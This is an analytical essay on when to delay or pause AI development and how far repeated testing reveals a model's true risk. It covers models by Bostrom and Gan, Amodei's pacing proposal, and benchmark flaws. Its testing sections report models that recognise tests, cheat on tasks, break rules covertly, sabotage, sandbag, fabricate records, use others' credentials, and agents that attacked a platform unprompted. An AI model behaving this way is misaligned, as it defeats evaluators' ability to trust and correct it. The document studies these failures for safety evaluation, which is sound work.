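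This reasoning fails if later users differ from the first ones. Few criminals are likely to join a trial, and those who do may behave well if they know someone is watching. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a limited release meant to reveal risks before a wider one. Such a release can show how a model behaves in ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence of what attackers would do with open access.

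Harms can also take time to appear. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a system's short-run effects can differ from its long-run ones, so some uncertainty remains after a trial, and it can be right to withdraw a system even if its results looked fairly mild. They mention that regulators already use pilot programmes for self-driving cars. Trials work well for cars because crashes are immediate and easy to count. A one-year trial of an AI tutor in a few schools could measure test scores, but not how well students will write ten years later, or what happens to teaching once every school has one.

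## What delay costs and whether the time reduces the danger

In most of the examples so far, the regulator learned more about a hazard during a delay, but the hazard itself stayed the same. A delay can also give researchers time to make the system safer. For the regulator with a prior of 12% and a break-even point of 10%, research that would remove the hazard in half of the cases where it exists lowers the probability to 6%. The regulator can then allow the system without ever learning whether the original version was dangerous. Sometimes, though, a year of testing shows that a system is dangerous but not how to fix it.

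If nobody uses the time to test systems or make them safer, a delay mostly just has costs.

### The costs

The most obvious harm of delay is that people go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. For most AI systems these benefits are money or convenience, but some systems could save lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year. If a sufficiently advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would lose tens of millions of lives. The actual loss depends on how many deaths the technology would prevent, which nobody knows.

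Rivals also use the time to catch up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead in AI and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan explains why catching up would take longer than the length of the lead. A follower advances partly by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If both countries pause, computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance by breaking the agreement. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a joint pause, but under six months two years later.

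The same problem exists between companies. In another of Gan's models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to all of them.

Finally, people remain exposed to the systems already in use.

### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the danger from a technology into two kinds. State hazard comes from being in a certain situation, such as having models of a given capability in use, and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. Step hazard comes from moving to a new situation, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and arises with each advance, however long the advance takes. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that the philosopher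 Toby Ord calls the second kind "transition risk".

Current models carry a state hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and moving to the next generation adds a one-time step hazard. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Suppose that the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard is 0.06. If the move takes 12 months, the total is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, or a 16% chance of catastrophe. If it takes 24 months, the total is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, or 26%. Slowing down raises the risk in this example because people spend longer with the current models and the next advance is no safer.

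Since a pause stops only the step hazard, and only while it lasts, it has to produce something that lowers the danger later. Gan writes the hazard rate as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model, v is the speed at which it improves, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of improvement, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard. If computing power stays the same during a short pause, each month of it reduces the total hazard by roughly

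mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the state hazard of the current model. A pause makes sense when a lot of danger lies ahead, the current model is fairly safe and research is productive. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failed one would kill everyone at once.

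If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance of failure. This holds for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Launching now or never is an unrealistic choice, so Bostrom also lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Under his assumptions, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about

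m₀(1 − P) − m₁,

where P is the current risk of failure, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). The first term is the chance that someone dies during the year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The second allows for the fact that most people also live through the year of waiting. The table applies this rule to risks that fall by a fixed percentage each year.

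| Risk if launched today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom also finds that an early launch is often best when safety progress is either very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

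The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, which gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, since most people are not yet old. At a launch risk of 20%, waiting a year is justified in the model only if it lowers the risk by at least 1.9 percentage points. With the actual death rate, 0.5 points would be enough.

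In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about the distant future usually favours waiting, because the extra centuries of life count for less. So does risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner. If medicine cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

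He also argues that the best time for a pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the actual system and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best pause at that stage lasts a few months to a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up earlier development to reach that stage sooner.

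In one version, developers also test the system as they make it safer. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's true risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Even these crude tests make a flexible plan better than a fixed launch date, because developers can launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. This is partly fair, since some of the paper's scenarios favour faster development, but most of them also include a pause before deployment. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that the calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would still quote it in favour of going faster. Bostrom replied that he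 does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth but thinks its implications are worth working out. He had advised readers in his introduction to the LessWrong post not to fixate on the numbers.

Whose interests count matters more than any of the numbers. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if their lives count, even a small reduction in risk could justify a very long delay. People alive today may also want their children and the rest of humanity to outlive them, and counting only their own life-years leaves this out.

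### Gan's risk ceiling and deadline

Gan asks when a government can both keep the danger below a set level and limit how far AI development falls behind schedule. He models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the model, the government caps the monthly hazard at 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also requires that no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

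Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.

At the usual 5% of a laboratory's computing power, safety research removes 8.3% of the remaining danger each month. Using all of the computing power makes research only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the usual progress needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with its square root. At that speed each halving takes 2.9 months. If a is the true productivity of safety research divided by the assumed productivity, then

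minimum time = 17.2/a months.

The laboratory has at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. If a is below about 0.57, the laboratory cannot keep both promises under any policy, because it would run out of time even if it did only safety research.

A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, since the laboratory also has to develop the final model. Gan therefore proposes that the laboratory spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This plan works if productivity (a) is at least 0.69. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

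At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% assumes a productivity of 1, at which the plan would leave only a 2% chance, so the comparison understates the plan's benefit. But customers would get no service for 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have had. Versions of the plan that lose less of that value depend on more productive research, as the table shows.

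| Plan | Lowest productivity that works | Loss to customers over two years | Loss over five years | Catastrophe risk at a productivity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% on safety | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

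The 18 months, the 75%, the number of companies and the year that a rival would need are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not forecasts based on measurements. The figure for the productivity of safety research also rests on the group's judgment, in this case that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan assumes that this is equivalent to a 12-month pause and works out how productive research would have to be for that to hold. He adds his own assumptions about how fast computing power grows and how much it helps.

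Other forecasters are less pessimistic. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe. He lowers the ceiling along with the danger, which leaves the minimum productivity at 0.57. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the danger of the final model would have to fall only about fourfold. That would take about six months of all-out safety research, and the minimum productivity would drop to about 0.21.

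A ceiling on the hazard also limits the total risk less than it seems to. A laboratory that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe. The risk in Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

If safety research is less productive than assumed, a laboratory can stay below the ceiling only by taking longer. With the method Gan uses to enforce the ceiling in his simulations, development would be 25 months late if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive. A government could instead fix the share of computing power that goes to each activity, which would make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the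 laboratory would spend longer with dangerous models.

### An early pause or a late one

Bostrom favours a pause near the end, but in Gan's scenario a pause works best at the start. The early models are fairly safe and almost all the danger is still to come, so a month of research at the usual rate helps most then. By about month 16, a short pause adds more danger than it removes. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

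This assumes that lessons from weak models apply fully to strong ones and that research doesn't become more productive as models improve. If half of the knowledge became useless by the end and research became three times as productive, the best time to pause would move to month 9. Pausing then would leave a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. The difference is small, and the hazard may exceed the ceiling before a late pause begins.

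An early pause also shortens the time a laboratory spends with the most dangerous models, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and development is faster afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing. But he assumes that rapid advances are no more dangerous than slow ones. If rapid advances are more dangerous, the faster development after a pause could cancel the gain.

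### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He believed that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if they used that time for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). He gave no calculation for this.

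Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people in significant ways. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers the models an excellent source of evidence about what can go wrong. He is claiming that safety research has become more productive. Gan's results depend on how productive that research is, but neither Amodei nor Gan has measured it.

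A delay reduces the danger only if developers spend the time on safety. Amodei wants them to work on alignment, testing, running their operations more carefully and understanding what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that moves its research computing power to safety during a pause learns roughly four times as fast as one that uses all its computing power to serve customers. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company to check what it is doing, but they might find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, since the two overlap.

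A year or two also has to be enough time to reduce the danger. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and recommends legislation that would include speed limits. He maintains that the right choices can make the risks very small, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

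Any slowdown longer than the lead requires rivals to slow down too. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Developers would also need to know during the slowdown whether the danger was falling. In Gan's scenario, the plan that starts with a year of safety research works at 70% of the assumed productivity but fails at 50%. A laboratory that could not tell which level it had reached might resume development too soon.

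## Whether more testing of a model brings us closer to the truth

A laboratory can't directly observe whether its models are becoming safer, so it has to test them, and a single test is rarely conclusive. If the laboratory keeps testing one unchanged model, its estimate of the danger may get steadily better or may settle on the wrong answer, depending on the kind of errors in the tests.

### Independent tests

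In the ideal case, the tests are independent and equally likely to err in either direction. If a single test is typically off by σ, the average of n tests is typically off by

σ/√n.

If a single test is typically off by 10 points, the average of four tests is off by about 5 points and the average of a hundred by about 1. Each extra test helps less than the one before, but enough tests can make the error as small as anyone wants.

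In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applies this reasoning to test questions by treating them as a random sample of all the questions testers could have asked. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error (the typical gap between this score and the true one) is √[s(1 − s)/n]. For a model that gets 80% of 100 questions right, the standard error is 4 points, so the true score probably lies between 72% and 88%. With 10,000 questions, the range narrows to 79.2%–80.8%.

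Real questions are often related, however. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to get several of them wrong. On a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula implied, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions.

Asking the same questions again helps even less. It averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the testers chose. In an example from Miller, endless repetition reduces the standard error by only about 42%. The remaining noise can be large enough to matter. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for analysing such tests, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

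### Errors that every test shares

Now suppose that the method itself is biased, so that every test is off by an extra b in the same direction. The typical error of the average becomes

√(b² + σ²/n).

Suppose every test shares a bias of 5 points and also has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. One test is then typically off by 11.2 points, the average of a hundred tests by 5.1, and the average of a million by 5.0. The laboratory can't detect the bias by comparing results, because it shifts them all equally. After a hundred tests, the laboratory would report a standard error of 1 point for an estimate that is off by about 5 points.

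The laboratory would do better to use several methods with unrelated biases. If it divided the hundred tests equally among four such methods, each with a typical bias of 5, the error would drop to about 2.7.

Faulty test questions are a common source of shared bias. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and three experts reviewed each problem before it went into the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly because the automatic checks required details that the problem description didn't mention. A model with a working solution would fail such a check every time. All the leading models that OpenAI examined had also seen some of the problems or solutions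 in training, which biased their scores upward.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the newer tasks were broken too. By then, the best model passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. Even if it solved all the sound tasks, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may not be real solutions, since some of the broken checks tested too little of what the task asked for.

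Mathematics tests have also contained errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

The rules for scoring a test can strongly affect its result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating.

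| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. More runs might narrow the ranges, but they would not show which row to believe. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, where it most needed them. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on a different kind of evidence to do so. Results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

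### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that people are testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI, found that this awareness made OpenAI's o3 model less likely to break rules secretly. Awareness also seems to grow without anyone intending it. In a training run meant only to improve capabilities, the share of responses in which the model explicitly reasoned about being in a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

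Good test results can be ambiguous. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate of it in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training may have changed what the model would do in real use, or the model may have become better at recognising the tests. Either change would produce the same low rate, so repeating the tests can't distinguish between them.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had significant awareness of being tested, which did not always appear in what the model wrote. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic later examined the internal workings of a newer version, Mythos 5.2, and linked awareness of the test to an actual choice in 43% of audit records. The post criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or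 in which direction.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, so a safety margin that assumes the opposite may adjust the results in the wrong direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real programming work. They did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. One possible reason is that they often misjudged the test's purpose. Models passed 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions.

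Even this test was useful for comparisons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. A regulator could therefore use the test to choose the safer of two models, but not to decide whether either was safe enough.

A small change to a test can also matter more than thousands of repetitions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2. When peralice added one sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark, its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, though peralice calls the result very tentative. A laboratory that ran only one version of the test could measure the model's cheating rate very precisely without learning how often it would cheat in real use.

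### Shared blind spots

Other tests look for a specific hazard and either find it or miss it. Suppose each test misses a real hazard 30% of the time and never flags a harmless system. A regulator who starts with an 8% probability of a hazard and sees ten clean tests would lower that probability to about one in two million, provided the misses are independent.

They may not be. There might be a 20% chance that the hazard, if it is real, is of a kind that none of the tests can detect, perhaps because they all use short tasks and the model misbehaves only in long ones. With a prior of μ, a chance q of such a blind spot and a miss rate m for each test otherwise, the probability of a hazard after n clean tests is

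μL/(μL + 1 − μ), where L = q + (1 − q)mⁿ.

L is the chance that a real hazard gets through all the tests. It can't fall below q, however many tests there are.

| Clean tests | Probability of a hazard if misses are independent | With a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.00005% | 1.7% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1.7% |

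Most of the benefit comes from the first three tests. In the earlier example where allowing the system was irreversible, restricting it for one period was worth 9.2 if a perfect test was coming. With these tests, which share a blind spot, the restriction is worth 6.0 if one is coming, 7.6 if three are coming and less than 7.8 however many are coming. With three tests that did not share a blind spot, it would be worth 9.0. A regulator who has seen three clean tests should therefore be willing to wait for a new kind of test but not for many more of the same kind.

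The remaining 1.7% is well below the 10% threshold at which that regulator would restrict the system. But a possible blind spot matters more when the potential harm is greater. If the harm were 1,000 a period instead of 100, the threshold would be 1%, and no number of clean tests of this kind would justify allowing the system.

In 2026, OpenAI staff began using a model that could work on a task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and designed new tests around these failures. Running the old tests more often would probably not have revealed them.

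### Failures that are rare

Even perfectly designed tests can miss rare failures. Results without a failure only limit how common failures can be. After n independent runs without a failure, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 runs. At a failure rate of 1%, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

The upper limit that testing can place on a model's failure rate falls slowly. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. The runs also have to be independent and similar to real use. If 300 failure-free runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 situations, and the model always does the same thing in a given situation, they provide only as much evidence as 30 runs, and the upper limit is about 10%.

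After Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a smaller model, o4-mini, to avoid covert rule-breaking, it still broke rules in 0.3% of test cases. At that rate, a laboratory that ran 300 tests would have a 41% chance of seeing no violations.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Tests of a model on its own can't show how much it would help someone do harm. For biological weapons, the most direct public evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

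In the study by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

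The trial was too small because the work was harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 8% chance of an effect that large and otherwise expects no effect. If the regulator looks only at whether the difference was statistically significant, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the trial's non-significant result lowers the 8% to about 5.5%. The same result from a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would have lowered it to 1.8%, but that trial would have needed more than 600 people.

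A larger trial of the same design would still be limited in elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better instructions, tools or repeated attempts. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps untrained beginners, while their trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve. They warn against treating the results as a worst case.

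According to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructed it to or on its own. Any of these problems makes a model look weaker than it is. Adding more participants or questions would measure more precisely what people got out of the model, but that could still be well below what it can do.

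### Where more testing did help

Despite its size, the trial narrowed the range of reasonable opinion. The few earlier hands-on studies were very small, short or both. Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of those with AI, or about 21 people, would complete the main sequence, but only four did. That forecast was clearly wrong for the models and beginners tested. The trial doesn't rule out the forecast that AI would roughly double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. Hong and colleagues also learned more from the same participants by recording how far each got, not only whether they finished.

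Testing better designed to draw out bad behavior has exposed problems that ordinary tests missed. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o4-mini to pursue a hidden goal of sabotaging a future model, then trained it to avoid covert actions. The second round of training largely suppressed the sabotage, but more determined testing still found cases. OpenAI now gives automated auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

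Testers can measure how often their methods miss a fault by planting one, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did. If good results lowered the chance of a shared blind spot from 20% to 5%, the floor in the earlier table would fall from 1.7% to 0.4%. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

Researchers can sometimes estimate a bias directly. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, then tested the model again. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly and other test results changed little, according to the company's report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The true bias could be larger, because the method worked less well on awareness that the model did not express.

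Independent checks also helped with the faulty benchmarks. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had automated investigators and human engineers review the suspicious tasks separately. One review found 27.4% of the benchmark broken and the other 34.1%. The gap is sizeable, but either figure is high enough to make the benchmark untrustworthy as it stood. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections to FrontierMath raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The old version was therefore still fairly reliable for comparing models.

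Outside testers are useful mainly if they bring different methods and have enough access to use them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists training data, monitoring systems and the internal workings of models, as well as behaviour, among the things they will examine. Some of these checks could catch problems that behavioural tests miss. However, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

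### Why failing a test shows more than passing one

Suppose a test catches 70% of real hazards and testers check every apparent failure, so that only 1% of harmless models have a confirmed failure. If a regulator initially puts the probability of a hazard at 8%, a confirmed failure raises it to 86%, while a pass lowers it to 2.6%. The failure shifts the odds much more than the pass does, multiplying them by 70 rather than dividing them by 3.3.

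One working example is enough to show that a model can help with a cyber attack, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every instruction, tool and user that might bring out the ability. When a model fails a safety test, testers can also repeat the test, read the record and look for a fault in the test. A pass gives them much less to examine, because a model that lacks an ability and one that is hiding it can produce the same answers. If there is a 20% chance that all the tests share a blind spot that would let a hazardous model pass, no number of passes can reduce the odds that the model is hazardous by more than a factor of five. Repeated failures can also share a cause, such as a broken test, but testers are more likely to find it by checking the record.

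The asymmetry is strongest when testers see a model do something harmful under realistic conditions. It is weaker for tests of what a model tends to do, since OpenAI's models followed warnings less often in the test than in real use. It is also weaker when a test measures knowledge as a proxy for harm. The models in the biology trial had outperformed experts on written tests, but beginners who used them did not complete significantly more of the work than beginners who did not. The high scores were much stronger evidence of the models' knowledge than of a beginner's ability to make a virus.

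Some failures are partly reassuring. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI detected and reported such incidents. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

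## Whether evidence keeps up with new models

Repeated tests make an estimate more precise only if the model stays the same. Developers release new models every few months and alter existing ones in between, so some of a laboratory's knowledge is about models it has since replaced.

### Tracking a moving hazard

Suppose a regulator wants to know how capable the newest model is and runs one test on each generation. Each test has an error variance of 4, which means it is typically off by 2 points. From one generation to the next, the model's true capability also changes by an unpredictable amount with a variance of 1. If P is the variance of the regulator's estimate after a test, it rises to P + 1 when the next model arrives, and the next test brings it down to

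4(P + 1)/(P + 5).

The uncertainty stops falling when each new model adds as much as the next test removes. At that point, the variance left after each test, P, satisfies P² + P − 4 = 0, so P is about 1.56 and the estimate is typically off by 1.25 points.

| Tests so far | Variance if the model never changes | Variance if each test is on a new generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.22 |
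| 3 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.56 |

Better tests lower this floor. Four independent tests on each generation would bring it to about 0.62, and perfect tests would bring it to zero. But even with perfect tests, a regulator deciding whether to let a developer train the next model would face a variance of 1 about that model, because nobody can test it yet.

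The calculation assumes that the regulator allows for the average rate of progress. A regulator who uses the same method but ignores a steady upward trend will always be about 1.6 generations' worth of progress behind. One who takes a simple average of the last ten tests will be 4.5 generations behind.

### How fast evidence goes out of date

If capability on some measure doubles every D months, the current system is 2^(t/D) times as capable as the one described by evidence that is t months old. With a doubling time of four months, the current system is about 2.8 times as capable as the one described by six-month-old evidence.

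Some delay is unavoidable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that evaluating one model takes one to two weeks or more, and that publication can come much later. Trials with people take longer. The biology trial with beginners was published in 2026 but used models from mid-2025.

A regulator can allow for delay by setting an alarm below the level it considers dangerous. The table assumes an alarm at a quarter of that level, two doublings below it.

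| Doubling time | How far behind six-month-old evidence is | Time from alarm level to dangerous level | Time left if the evidence is six months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 16 months | 10 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 9.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 4 months | None (2 months late) |

The first two doubling times are real estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI made the first estimate in November 2025 and revised it to the second three months later.

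### The record on cyber attacks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute arrived at these figures. AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates time horizons as METR does, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a one-year forecast based on the first estimate would have been too low by about half. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

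The evidence for the 4.7-month estimate was fairly solid. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's separate tests of software tasks. The evidence about the newest models was much weaker because the test had become too easy. It contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

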